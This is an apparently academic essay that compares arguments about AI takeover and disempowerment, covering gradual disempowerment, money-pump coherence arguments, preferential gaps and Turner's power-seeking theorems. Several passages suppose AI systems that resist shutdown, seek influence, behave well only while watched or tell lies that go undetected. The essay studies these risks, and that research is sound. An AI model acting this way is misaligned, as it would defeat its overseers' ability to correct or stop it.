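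The behavioural account is a good answer to anyone who, like Brooks, doubts that a machine can have wants or intentions. It is less effective against the charge that advocates assume a single stable goal, because that charge is also about behaviour: critics doubt that a capable system will keep steering toward the same outcome when its situation changes.

If we take the intentional stance toward a chess engine and assume that it wants to win, we can predict its moves very well, but we would also wrongly predict that it will protect its power cable. Similarly, someone can predict a language model's offers in a negotiation by treating it as a keen buyer, and then have to treat it as a keen seller in the next conversation. We could still attribute a single goal to the model by saying that it wants to do whatever the conversation calls for. But that description fits almost anything the model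 might do, so we can't use it to predict whether the model would resist a shutdown.

Yudkowsky and Soares therefore still assume a stable goal, but they use the word "reliably" to restate that assumption as a claim about behaviour. The restatement is still useful because researchers can test it without first settling what a desire is, by changing a system's circumstances and seeing whether it keeps steering toward the same result.

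Carlsmith sketches a similar argument in a footnote to his 2021 report. If a system promotes some outcome in a wide range of complicated situations, and there is good reason to expect it to do the same in a new situation where gaining power would promote that outcome, then it is reasonable to expect the system to seek power. He also notes a weakness in this argument. If developers trained the system to produce the outcome without visible power-seeking, it may show the same restraint in the new situation, or it may have learned restraint only where its trainers could see it, and nobody can tell which from the definition of wanting.

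### Disasters without a single optimiser

Paul Christiano, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, gave up even more of the classic picture in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. He thought a sudden takeover by one machine was unlikely and described two other ways of losing control. In one, as quoted in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), machine learning improves our ability to "get what we can measure" and so causes a "slow-rolling catastrophe". Reported crime is easier to measure than actual crime, and customer satisfaction is easier to measure than whether a company has helped its customers. If AI systems become very good at improving such numbers, the police may discourage people from reporting crimes. Society then has the same problem as Russell's optimiser, which neglects every variable its objective leaves out.

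No system in this scenario has to seek power, and each can do exactly what its owner asked. People lose control because the same kind of system also produces the reports they would have used to notice that something was wrong.

Christiano's other story does involve motives. Training may favour systems that try to expand their influence, because such systems have good reason to perform well while people are watching. Many of them could do useful work for years. If a war or a large cyberattack then disrupted the checks on them, they could all fail people at the same time. For this to happen, the systems need a lasting tendency to seek influence, but they don't need to share a goal or form a single agent.

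In 2021, the AI researcher Andrew Critch described how competition between companies could cause a disaster. Companies automate their management because automated firms make decisions faster, and then prefer to deal with each other because human partners slow them down. They form what Critch calls a production web, a network that mines, manufactures and trades without needing human workers or customers. People realise too late that the firms are using up things that humans need and machines don't, such as drinkable water and breathable air. If one company stops, its competitors take over its business. Critch thinks that asking which agent caused the disaster misses the point, because the process would continue with different agents.

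By 2024, in a passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote, Critch put the chance of extinction through this kind of gradual handover at 50 per cent, in addition to the other risks from AI. He expected most of that danger between 2030 and 2040. The figure is a personal judgement, and other advocates disagree with the emphasis. Carlsmith wrote in 2021 that he would feel substantially better if developers could get AI systems to do what their designers intend. His optimism makes sense because the owners of the firms in Critch's story would suffocate too. For the story to work, they must have lost control of their companies, or must put avoiding bankruptcy ahead of preventing suffocation until it is too late.

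### How a state could stop needing its citizens

Kulveit and colleagues make the most detailed case for harm without a unified optimiser. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mostly because these institutions cannot function without human work. If AI replaces that work, the institutions lose much of their reason to look after people, even if every AI system follows its instructions. Their clearest mechanism concerns taxes.

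Suppose a country's economy produces 100 units of income a year and 60 go to workers, about the share American workers have received for more than a century. A 30 per cent tax on all income raises 30 units, 18 of them from wages. If a general strike halves wages for a year and nothing else changes, the government loses 9 units, or 30 per cent of its revenue. The government therefore has a strong reason to listen to the strikers, and to pay for schools that will make their children productive.

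Companies then replace most of their workers with AI, because those that don't will lose business to those that do. The economy grows to 300 units, but wages fall to 15. The same tax now raises 90 units, of which only 4.5 come from wages, so an identical strike costs the government 2.5 per cent of its revenue. Workers still have the right to strike, but striking no longer accomplishes much.

People may still be better off. If the government pays out half its revenue, they receive 45 units plus 10.5 in after-tax wages, compared with 42 in after-tax wages before. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, because people are richer than before but have a smaller share of control. Redistribution also makes the problem harder to reverse, because citizens now rely on payments from a government that no longer depends on them for money.

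Elections and the threat of revolt could still protect them, but the same competition that drives companies to automate also drives states to automate their administration and armed forces. A government that relies on millions of officials and soldiers has to consider that they might refuse orders, and it no longer has to once obedient machines replace them. AI companies can also spend part of their profits on lobbying for laws that let them automate more. All of this could weaken democracy without any AI system planning to do so.

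Kulveit and colleagues support the mechanism with the example of rentier states, which get much of their income from oil or other resources and tend to depend less on their citizens. This is evidence that the source of a government's money affects how it treats people. But the effect isn't automatic, since Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and still is one. Countries that automate with strong institutions might do equally well if they act before those institutions weaken.

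Culture could also change without anyone intending it. After users posted their strange conversations with Bing Chat in 2023, its hostile "Sydney" character entered the training data of later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company, falls into similar behaviour after a few lines of prompting. They acknowledge that the harm so far is small, but the character spread without any goal of spreading, because models could easily reproduce it.

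### The arguments compared

The table sets out what each argument needs in order to reach a worldwide loss of human control.

| Argument | Unity | Stable goal | Open-ended scope | Overwhelming competence | Source of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's paperclip maximiser | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The goal itself |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Yes | Yes, in behaviour | Yes | Yes | The goal itself |
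| Carlsmith | No | As long as the plan | Long enough to gain and use power | Of the systems together | Competition for power |
| Christiano: measured targets | No | No | In the use of targets | Of the systems together | Poor measures |
| Christiano: influence-seeking | No | A lasting tendency | Yes | Of the systems together | Competition for influence |
| Critch | No | No | In economic competition | Of the automated firms | Side effects of production |
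| Kulveit and colleagues | No | No | In economic and political competition | Of the systems together | People are no longer needed |

Unity is the easiest assumption to give up. Open-ended scope is harder to remove, but in the accounts by Critch and by Kulveit and colleagues it comes from competition among firms and states, so nobody needs to program it into a machine. Overwhelming competence remains in every row, because people cannot lose control of the world to systems that are worse than they are at running it, however many there are.

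The critics' charge therefore doesn't apply to all advocates. The tax example doesn't involve a speculative character, but it does depend on a speculative economy in which AI can do nearly all human work and people let it. Anyone who doubts that this will happen has as much reason to doubt the conclusion as someone who doubts that the paperclip maximiser will exist.

### Garfinkel's objections

Critics can also reply that advocates who weaken their premises should expect weaker conclusions. Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, supports work on AI safety but finds the classic arguments weak. In an interview published as *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), he complains that those arguments depend on toy thought experiments and on vague concepts such as goals, general intelligence and "optimisation power".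 He doubts that either is strong evidence about real systems. The planner that divides its budget between a factory and a river filter is a toy thought experiment of this kind. It shows that a more thorough search can make a bad objective more harmful, but not that real AI systems resemble the planner.

The word "goal" is vague enough that its meaning can change partway through an argument. A coding agent has a goal in the sense that it will try several ways to make a program pass its tests. An AI system that takes over the world needs a goal in a much stronger sense, one that lasts for the whole project and outweighs everything else the system has learned to care about. There is plenty of evidence for the weaker kind of goal, and it is easy to mistake it for evidence of the stronger kind. Carlsmith lists unclear abstractions about agency among the most likely ways his own argument could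 mislead, and his definitions reduce the problem but don't remove it.

Garfinkel also objects to predicting a technology by counting its possible designs. Most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open, but passengers don't expect an open window, because engineers choose among the designs. Similarly, we can't infer much about the goals developers will produce from the fact that most possible goals would be bad for people. Carlsmith relies on a mild version of the counting argument when he suggests that many objectives would lead a system to behave well in training for strategic reasons, while only a few would make it value good behaviour for its own sake. He adds that developers might find and correct the bad cases.

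In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to strengthen the case for instrumental convergence by proving theorems about power-seeking. David Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* challenges theorems of this kind, including Turner's and an earlier one by Soares and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. Even a flawless theorem about all possible goals would not answer Garfinkel's question, because training does not pick goals at random.

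Like Pinker, Garfinkel expects people to learn from small failures if progress is gradual. Carlsmith agrees that warnings are likely but is less confident that people will respond well. Developers who punish a system for lying may teach it to tell only the lies they can't detect. Governments still haven't solved climate change, even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896. But climate change is a slow problem, and although it is very damaging, it has not destroyed humanity.

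Garfinkel said in 2020 that the newer arguments seemed more plausible to him than the classic ones, but that many amounted to a couple of blog posts. Carlsmith has since written a full-length version of one of these arguments, and Kulveit and colleagues have written another. The complaint about missing detail is therefore out of date, but the one about vague concepts still applies to any argument that depends on what an AI system is trying to do.

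### Which arguments still reach extinction

By Carlsmith's own estimates, the last steps are much harder. He puts the probability at about 13.5 per cent that his first four premises all hold, which would mean that AI systems that seek power cause more than $1 trillion of damage. He gives only a 40 per cent chance that such a disaster would go on to permanently disempower almost everyone, so in most cases people would recover control.

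Humans could also be disempowered without being killed. Carlsmith mentions biological weapons and machines that ignore what humans need to survive, but he adds that AI systems could gain much of their power peacefully by selling useful goods and services. In his argument, humans permanently lose control, and extinction is one way that might happen. In Christiano's story about measured targets, humans lose control gradually, while in his story about influence-seeking systems they lose it suddenly. Neither story requires that everyone die.

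Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that everyone would die, for much the same reason as in Bostrom's paperclip story. This follows fairly directly from their premises, but those premises are very close to the ones the critics call speculative. Critch describes how extinction could happen without a unified machine, but he has to assume that owners, voters and governments all fail to protect their water and air over many years.

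Kulveit and colleagues are more cautious. Their main conclusion is that people could permanently lose their influence over the future, though they describe extinction as plausible. Extinction would require relative disempowerment to become absolute. AI companies might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until food became unaffordable, and governments that no longer needed their citizens might not intervene.

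*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that in them technology keeps advancing without interruption while humans lose power. This is questionable, because a country with collapsing institutions might struggle to build chips and power stations. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that machines would maintain their own supply chains by then, but that would require automation to be nearly complete before institutions start to collapse.

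One of their historical comparisons also supports the milder outcome. They cite Beren Millidge's point that the English landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution, despite starting with most of the wealth. But the aristocrats didn't starve, because the law still protected their property and the new economy still produced food. People who lost their economic role to AI would face extinction only if those protections also failed. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz warn that humans might become too weak to defend their property rights.

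## Whether competence makes a system maximise expected utility

Carlsmith left expected utility out of his definitions, and the disasters that Critch and Kulveit describe don't require a system that maximises it. But Omohundro and Yudkowsky argue that a sufficiently capable system will behave like an expected-utility maximiser, whatever its designers intended, because inconsistent choices waste resources and a capable system would stop making them. If they are right, advocates don't have to assume a unified optimiser because they can predict one from competence alone, and the critics' charge would be much weaker.

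### The money pump

The usual example is an agent with circular preferences. It prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and it will pay a dollar to swap what it has for something it prefers. Suppose it starts with B and meets a trader who owns A and C.

| Offer | Swap | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| First | B for A | $1 |
| Second | A for C | $2 |
| Third | C for B | $3 |

The agent liked every swap, but it now has the B it started with and three dollars less. The trader can repeat the cycle until the agent has no money left. Decision theorists call a strategy dominated if another available strategy would have left the agent better off in some respect it cares about and worse off in none. Here, refusing every offer dominates accepting them all.

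Omohundro calls such weaknesses vulnerabilities. He expected self-improving systems to find and remove them, which he thought would leave preferences that some utility function can represent. Yudkowsky argues that if an inconsistency is obvious enough for us to predict, a strong enough optimisation process would already have eliminated it. A much more intelligent agent might still have subtle inconsistencies, but he thinks we should model it as a maximiser because we could not say in advance where it would deviate.

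The pump works only on an agent that considers each offer separately. An agent that knows about all three offers, and knows that the trader will leave as soon as it refuses one, can reason backwards. If it held C, it would accept the third offer and end up with B. Accepting the second offer therefore means finishing with B, while refusing means keeping A, which it prefers. So it accepts the first offer, refuses the second and ends up with A for a dollar. Its preferences are still circular, but it has paid for something it wanted. Philosophers have designed more elaborate pumps that work on some agents who plan ahead, but an agent's losses evidently depend on its planning as well as its preferences.

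### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

An agent can avoid circular preferences and still not be an expected-utility maximiser. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires an agent's preferences among lotteries, which are gambles whose outcomes have known probabilities, to satisfy four axioms.

| Axiom | What it requires | An agent that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent | Cannot rank a career in music against one in medicine, even after a small pay rise in one of them |
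| Transitivity | If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z | The agent in the money pump |
| Continuity | If it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse | Refuses any risk of death, however small, for any gain |
| Independence | Mixing the same chance of a third outcome into two lotteries doesn't change which it prefers | Most people in the Allais paradox, described below |

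The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function U represents them, meaning that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility.

The proof also provides a way to find U, and the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* introduces it as a method of measuring an agent's utilities from its preferences between outcomes and lotteries. Suppose Russell's coffee robot likes delivering hot coffee best and delivering nothing least. We give hot coffee a utility of 1 and no coffee a utility of 0. We then offer the robot a choice between delivering lukewarm coffee for certain and a gamble between hot coffee and none, and raise the chance of hot coffee until the robot is indifferent. If this happens at 70 per cent, lukewarm coffee has a utility of 0.7. We can now predict new choices. An even chance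 of hot or lukewarm coffee has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85, so the robot will prefer it to an 80 per cent chance of hot coffee and a 20 per cent chance of none, which has an expected utility of 0.8.

The utility function is therefore a summary of preferences that the robot already has. The theorem gives no reason to expect a machine's preferences to satisfy the axioms, and it has nothing to do with losing money. People don't always satisfy the axioms either. In an example from the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. If we set the utility of nothing at zero, the first preference implies that 0.11 × U($1m) is greater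 than 0.10 × U($5m), and the second implies the reverse, so no utility function for money fits both.

To get from competence to maximisation, Omohundro and Yudkowsky therefore need an argument that violating each axiom leaves the agent worse off. The circular pump supports transitivity. For continuity, the philosopher Adam Bales pointed out in 2023 that nobody had produced a pump. The nearest thing is an agent that would pay a penny to avoid a one in ten chance of some terrible outcome, and the same penny to avoid a one in a billion chance. The agent has no guaranteed loss, because it gets a little safety for its penny, though its behaviour may look odd. Bales adds that a system designed to prevent suffering might reasonably behave this way if it thought infinite suffering was possible.

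### A utility function for any behaviour

Even a sound argument for all four axioms might tell us very little about what a machine will do. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, a post from 2018, showed that some utility function fits any behaviour whatever, as long as the function can depend on the whole history of what has happened. Let h be the history so far and a the next action. Then define

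U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would in fact take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

If a machine lights a red or green lamp on each of three turns and always shows red, red, green, Shah's function gives it one point per turn, or three in total. Any other sequence scores at most two, so the machine is a perfect maximiser. The same method produces a utility function for each of the eight possible sequences, so knowing that the machine maximises expected utility doesn't help us predict which lamp it will light.

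The recipe also works for the victim of the money pump. If we give the victim a point for each swap, it scores three by handing over its dollars, while an agent that keeps its money scores less. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, makes the same point with an airline passenger. Somebody who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home is back where she started with less money, but the airline hasn't exploited her if she wanted the trip. We can't tell whether a series of choices is wasteful until we know what the chooser cares about.

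Supporters of the argument can reply that no sensible person would attribute such a utility function to a machine. Shah's function just describes the machine's behaviour, so it is as complicated as that behaviour. If we allow only functions of the final outcome, such as which goods the agent owns and how much money it has left, the pumped agent doesn't maximise any function that values money. Bales also thinks it plausible that advanced systems will have fairly simple utility functions, because those are easier to compute.

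That reply is reasonable, but it adds an assumption about the machine's preferences that was supposed to follow from competence. Shah accepts that people may build goal-directed agents for other reasons, but he argues that we can't infer goal-directedness from intelligence and the coherence theorems alone.

### Preferences with gaps

In 2023, another philosopher, Elliott Thornley, objected to a different part of the argument. He argued that an agent can avoid every dominated strategy without having complete preferences, and an agent without complete preferences can't be an expected-utility maximiser.

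Thornley distinguishes indifference from what he calls a preferential gap. An agent that is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either pot if somebody adds a dollar to it, whereas a preferential gap remains after a small improvement to one option. Suppose a program that advises a town on an empty site has no preference between a library and a park. If it still has no preference when the park is improved with a bench, it has a preferential gap. No utility function can describe this. If the library and the plain park had equal utilities, the program would prefer the park with the bench to the library, and if their utilities were unequal, it would already prefer one of them.

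A pump for such an agent needs a third option. Suppose the program prefers the full library to a library with fewer desks, but has a gap between the park and either library. It faces two decisions and knows about both in advance. At the first, it can choose the full library or continue. If it continues, it must choose between the park and the library with fewer desks.

| Path | Result | Does the program lose anything? |
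|---|---|---|
| Choose at the first decision | Full library | No |
| Continue, then choose the park | Park | No, because it doesn't prefer the full library to the park |
| Continue, then choose the smaller library | Smaller library | Yes, because it could have had the full one |

The program's preferences allow the last path but don't require it. The program may continue because it doesn't prefer the full library to the park, and it may then choose the smaller library because it doesn't prefer the park to the smaller library. Thornley proposes that the program never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, if it passes up the full library, it will then choose the park.

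He shows that this rule protects the agent from every money pump that exploits gaps in its preferences. The rule also never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided that they are transitive and the agent can foresee the offers it will receive and its own later choices. If it can't foresee them, its losses may be due to ignorance rather than a defect in its preferences.

The details of the rule matter. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, had suggested that an agent with gaps in its preferences should swap only for something it strictly prefers. In the town example, a program following that rule would keep the smaller library even if it could swap it for the park and then swap the park for the full library, because it would refuse the first swap.

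Thornley concluded that there are no coherence theorems, meaning theorems showing that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy. The theorems usually cited, such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, either don't mention dominated strategies or assume completeness from the start. Shah objected to this use of the word "theorem". He offered a short proof that an agent which puts a price on every exchange must have transitive preferences if nobody can money-pump it. He acknowledged that putting a price on every exchange already assumes completeness, and he agreed with Thornley that completeness is the doubtful axiom.

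An agent that follows Thornley's rule is still consistent in a sense, since it has to remember which options it turned down and act on that throughout a series of choices. Over a long series, its refusals would rule out more and more options, and its behaviour might become hard to distinguish from that of an agent with a complete ranking. The result is an obstacle to inferring that a competent system maximises expected utility, but it doesn't suggest that capable machines will be disorganised.

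Gaps could also matter for safety. Omohundro's chess robot blocks the engineer because it strictly prefers running to being unplugged. A robot with a gap between those two outcomes has no such preference, and a slightly better chance of winning games wouldn't necessarily create one. It might still block the engineer arbitrarily, so its designers would have to make sure that it chose safely when it had no preference.

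### What consistency costs

Bales has a more practical objection. Even if inconsistency makes an agent exploitable, a capable agent might not bother to remove it.

He points to organisations that compete hard and remain exploitable. Many company boards decide by majority vote. Suppose a board has three members who rank three strategies as follows:

| Member | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
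| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

Suppose a board of three decides by majority vote. Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Alice and Carol prefer Z to X. The board's preferences form a cycle, like those of the agent in the money pump, although each member's ranking is consistent. Yet companies with such boards survive. The chair might put each decision to the vote only once, and a rival trying to exploit the cycle would need to know how everyone will vote and have something to sell at every stage.

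An outsider would need similar knowledge and opportunities to exploit an AI system's inconsistent preferences with a money pump, so immunity is worth little if no outsider can do this. The protection is also narrow, because fraudsters usually take people's money by lying to them, and an agent with perfectly consistent preferences can still be deceived.

Consistency also has drawbacks. Calculating the expected utility of every action quickly becomes impossible as an agent's picture of the world becomes more detailed, and developers could spend the effort of making a system consistent on teaching it about finance or fraud instead. An AI that designs its own successor might also have a reason to keep a cycle in its preferences. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. To make its successor consistent, it would have to remove one of those preferences. If it removed the preference for C over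 A, the successor might pay to exchange C for A, which the designer would regard as paying for something worse.

Bales's examples are better evidence about weak pressures than strong ones. A board meets a few times a month, while an AI system might make thousands of purchases a day from rivals that use AI to look for its mistakes. Bales accepts that such pressure may push a system closer to maximising expected utility, particularly in the situations where it is most likely to lose something. That is a much weaker claim than that a competent system will maximise it in every situation.

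### Grace's reply

Grace, the founder of AI Impacts, defends that weaker claim. She agrees that any behaviour fits some utility function, but replies that an observer's ability to invent one doesn't make the system consistent. If its internal preferences conflict, it has a reason to change.

Her example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then accepts a $7 upgrade that adds morning classes, and later a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The membership now costs $6 a week and includes morning classes the user can't attend. An observer could call this rational by supposing that the program likes agreeing to things. But if it wants its user to have a good membership and to save money, it is wasting $52 a year by its own standards.

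Grace describes three ways such waste could lead to more consistent systems. The program might notice the waste and correct itself, its developers might correct it, or more consistent competitors might replace it. She thinks the correction will usually make a system more goal-directed, with similar aims that it pursues more effectively. The assistant will probably settle on a steady trade-off between gym classes and money, and is unlikely to develop a strong preference for some exact sequence of purchases. She compares an inconsistent agent to a company that makes little progress in any direction because its three successive chief executives undo one another's work.

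She says she doesn't know how strong this pressure is, and notes that people still choose inconsistently between Allais's gambles after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. The argument doesn't obviously apply to a system with nothing inside it that resembles preferences, though its developers' preferences and competition may have a similar effect.

Grace's reply seems right against anyone who thinks Shah made coherence irrelevant. Inconsistency creates pressure to change only where somebody notices or suffers the loss, though, and that need not be the system as a whole. A single agent that wanted both a low price and a high one would be wasting its effort. But when two copies of one assistant negotiate against each other, one for a buyer and the other for a seller, each customer gets what they paid for and has no reason to make the copies agree. Pressure for consistency could therefore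 make the assistant a steadier negotiator within each job without giving it a goal that spans both.

Grace gives another example, in which an owner's preferences can extend the pressure. An assistant that values red balls more on Tuesdays isn't inconsistent, because it can have different tastes on different days. But if its owner refuses a ball at $13 and the assistant buys one for $15 the next day because it is Tuesday, the two together have wasted money, so the owner has a reason to change the assistant. In this case the pressure moves the assistant towards its owner's goals, which is what designers want.

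### Why most goals favour staying on

The coherence arguments concern whether a system has a utility function at all. A separate group of theorems assumes that a system already has a goal and concerns how often that goal would favour keeping power. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021) proves some of those Thorstad challenges.

They use Markov decision processes, which are simple models of an agent in an environment. Each has a finite list of states, a list of actions and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A reward function assigns a number to every state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns as much reward as possible.

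The core of their result appears in a model with four outcomes, each permanent once reached. A robot can let somebody shut it down, which leads to the outcome "off", or it can stay on and choose any of three others, X, Y and Z. Suppose we don't know the robot's goal, so we draw a utility for each outcome independently from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome then has a one in four chance of having the highest utility. The robot accepts shutdown only when "off" has the highest utility, so it stays on under three goals in four.

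Turner and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on random draws. Any four different utilities, such as 9, 5, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Six of these give the highest utility to "off", and the other 18, again three quarters, favour staying on. The general theorem extends this counting to environments where one choice leads to a larger set of possible final conditions that includes a copy of the set available after the other choice. For any reward function, at least as many rearrangements then favour the larger set as favour the smaller.

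They define power as the average reward an agent could obtain from a state across many possible goals, after some adjustments. If each utility in the robot example is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, being off is worth 0.5 on average and the best of the three other outcomes is worth 0.75. The robot that stays on therefore has more power in this sense, only because it can choose among those outcomes.

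In one illustration, from the video game *Pac-Man*, a ghost will kill the player if the player goes left. Going right keeps thousands of possible futures open, so it is the better move under most reward functions, even though most of those functions are nothing like the game's ordinary score.

The result about avoiding shutdown assumes that the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. If it maximised only its next reward, and each of two choices led to a different new state, each choice would be better for half of randomly chosen goals. The theorem therefore depends on something like the open-ended scope that Drexler's services lack.

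A "tendency" can also be very slight. If one choice leads to 1,000 final outcomes and the other to 1,001, the second is better for only about 50.02 per cent of random goals. Shutdown is an exception because it rules out almost all other outcomes.

### Where the goals come from

The three-quarters figure depends on treating all arrangements of the utilities as equally likely. Turner and colleagues say in a footnote that some arrangements may be more likely in practice, and in their discussion that designers usually try to specify good reward functions. A small change to the robot example shows how much that assumption matters.

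Suppose an operator has asked the robot to shut down, so that reaching X, Y or Z means disobeying. All utilities again start between 0 and 1, but training has given the robot an aversion to disobedience that subtracts 1 from the utilities of X, Y and Z. "Off" now always has the highest utility, so the share of goals that favour staying on falls from three quarters to zero. Three of the four outcomes still require staying on, but their utilities are no longer drawn from the same distribution as the utility of "off".

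Training could also have the opposite effect. If developers reward a robot for finishing its work and give it nothing when somebody interrupts it, all three outcomes might gain a bonus of 1, and every goal would favour staying on. We can't tell by counting outcomes which kind of training developers will use or how well it will work.

Turner and his co-authors listed other limits. Their theorems cover optimal policies in finite models, but trained systems rarely behave optimally and usually observe only part of their surroundings. In some environments, most goals don't justify a detour to gain power. They also wrote that they did not yet understand when an agent that seeks power in their sense would take power away from others; in the robot example, X, Y and Z might all be harmless.

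*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), a later paper by Turner, drops the requirement of optimal behaviour. It extends the theory to any "retargetable" way of making decisions, roughly one that we can direct toward different outcomes by changing a setting such as its goal. Poor reasoning therefore doesn't by itself remove the tendency to seek power. Suppose the robot is too limited to compare all four outcomes, so it looks at two at random and chooses the better one. With randomly drawn goals, no outcome has an advantage over any other, so the robot still ends up switched off only a quarter of the time.

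A theorem about most reward functions applies directly to a system only if the reward function is the goal the system actually pursues. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), predicts that trained policies will tend to seek power "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on". About a month later, he argued in an essay that we shouldn't expect policies to optimise that function by default. He argued that reward strengthens whatever processes in the network led to it, and that those processes need not aim at reward. A dog that gets a biscuit for sitting may acquire a habit of sitting without planning how to get more biscuits. If he is right, the theorem doesn't directly describe the networks that developers train with those reward functions.

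Philosophers have since questioned how much results about random goals can show. Dmitri Gallow separates the claim that power would be useful for many goals from the prediction that superintelligent agents will pursue it. He easily finds exceptions to the strongest version of the first claim, such as an agent whose only goal is to end its own existence. He then uses decision theory to look for biases in ideally rational agents with randomly selected desires. He finds some, including a bias towards keeping one's present desires and another towards choices that leave more options open. But he finds no general bias towards several other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and he thinks his results give at best weak support to a prediction of catastrophe. Gallow disagrees with Turner less than he may seem to, because Turner's theorem is also mainly about keeping options open.

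### What follows for trained systems

Training probably removes some inconsistencies from a network's preferences, even though developers don't check them against von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. A coding agent that renames a file, changes it back and then renames it again takes longer to finish, so developers who reward quick work will make this less common. But an agent loses nothing by indenting code with tabs for one customer and spaces for another, and developers would probably penalise it for using the same style for both. The pressure that Grace describes can therefore favour consistency within a job and flexibility between jobs, and how far a consistent goal extends may depend on how long the jobs are.

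A trained system will therefore often have a reason to avoid shutdown if it has stable preferences about the distant future, plans well enough to act on them and places no special value on accepting correction. That is a serious warning about such a system, but Omohundro and Yudkowsky need evidence that competence produces those preferences, because the theorems assume them. For the same reason, the failure of their argument doesn't show that capable systems will be safe.

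Researchers can measure whether a model's choices are consistent, but consistent choices wouldn't show that it has goals beyond its current task. Drexler's translator, whose preferences concern only the current page, could pass every test of consistency. Researchers would also have to find out what the model's preferences are about, and whether it still acts on them when the task changes or somebody tries to stop it.

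## Whether economic pressure produces agents

Even if competence doesn't make a system goal-directed, people may build goal-directed systems because they would be useful. This argument relies on customers and competition rather than on theorems about coherence. But a company may want a system that acts without asking permission, or one that can work on the same job for a week. A system could do both without the unlimited pursuit of a single goal that critics call speculative.

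### Karnofsky's tool AI

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped run, would not recommend donations to the institute, which later became MIRI. One of his objections, an early version of the critics' charge, was that the institute seemed to assume that a central utility function would drive advanced AI. He thought Omohundro's paper on AI drives made the same assumption.

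Karnofsky's alternative was tool AI, a system that answers or advises and leaves action to people. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, displays the best one and lets the driver pick another. As he described it, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity. The tool then shows its user the result, along with the likely consequences and the alternatives, while the agent carries out the action. Wherever programmers can separate calculation from execution, they can leave out the execution. Karnofsky thought this was possible for nearly all existing software, and that a tool should be the default picture of advanced AI.

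He had already heard the reply that people racing for power would choose agents. He answered that anyone reckless enough to release an untested agent would also ignore a theory of how to make it safe, so the sensible remedy was security measures to stop them. That is a reasonable answer to a question about where to donate, but it leaves open whether competition would lead people to build agents.

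Yudkowsky replied within months. He argued that an adviser clever enough to be worth having would contain much of the same machinery as an agent, including a model of the world and a planner, and that its designers would face many of the same problems. He didn't claim that advanced AI could only be an agent. Presenting the result is also harder than it sounds. If the system recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, its users can't check the prediction. Designers could reward the system when users' expectations turn out to be accurate, but it might then favour plans with predictable results over plans with good ones.

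Yudkowsky also doubted that giving advice is the natural role of software. Computers reallocate memory without the user's approval, and cars apply stability control in a skid without the driver's. He thought the drawbacks of requiring human approval usually outweigh the benefits, and that programmers require it only where they don't.

### What a human in the loop costs

Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) developed this into the best-known case against tool AI. Part of the case rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps come to take up most of the time. If a human overseer takes half the time needed for a trading decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed.

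To see the size of the effect, suppose an online shop gets 1,000 refund requests a day and an AI system decides each one in ten seconds. An employee paid $40 an hour takes five minutes to review a decision. The system makes ten serious mistakes a day, six of them among the 50 requests it marks as risky. Reviewers catch four out of five mistakes in the decisions they review.

| | Staff review everything | Staff review the 50 risky requests | Nobody reviews |
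|---|---|---|---|
| Review time per day | 83 hours 20 minutes | 4 hours 10 minutes | None |
| Employees on eight-hour shifts | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Cost of review per day | $3,333 | $167 | $0 |
| Average mistakes that get through | 2 | 5.2 | 10 |

Reviewing every request catches eight mistakes at about $417 each, so it pays only if a mistake costs the shop more than that. If a better model makes one mistake a day instead of ten, the cost rises to about $4,170 per mistake caught, and the shop has less reason to employ the reviewers even though they are as good as before. It can still keep some of them to review the 50 risky requests. At ten mistakes a day, reviewing those requests costs about $35 per mistake caught, compared with about $990 for the other 950.

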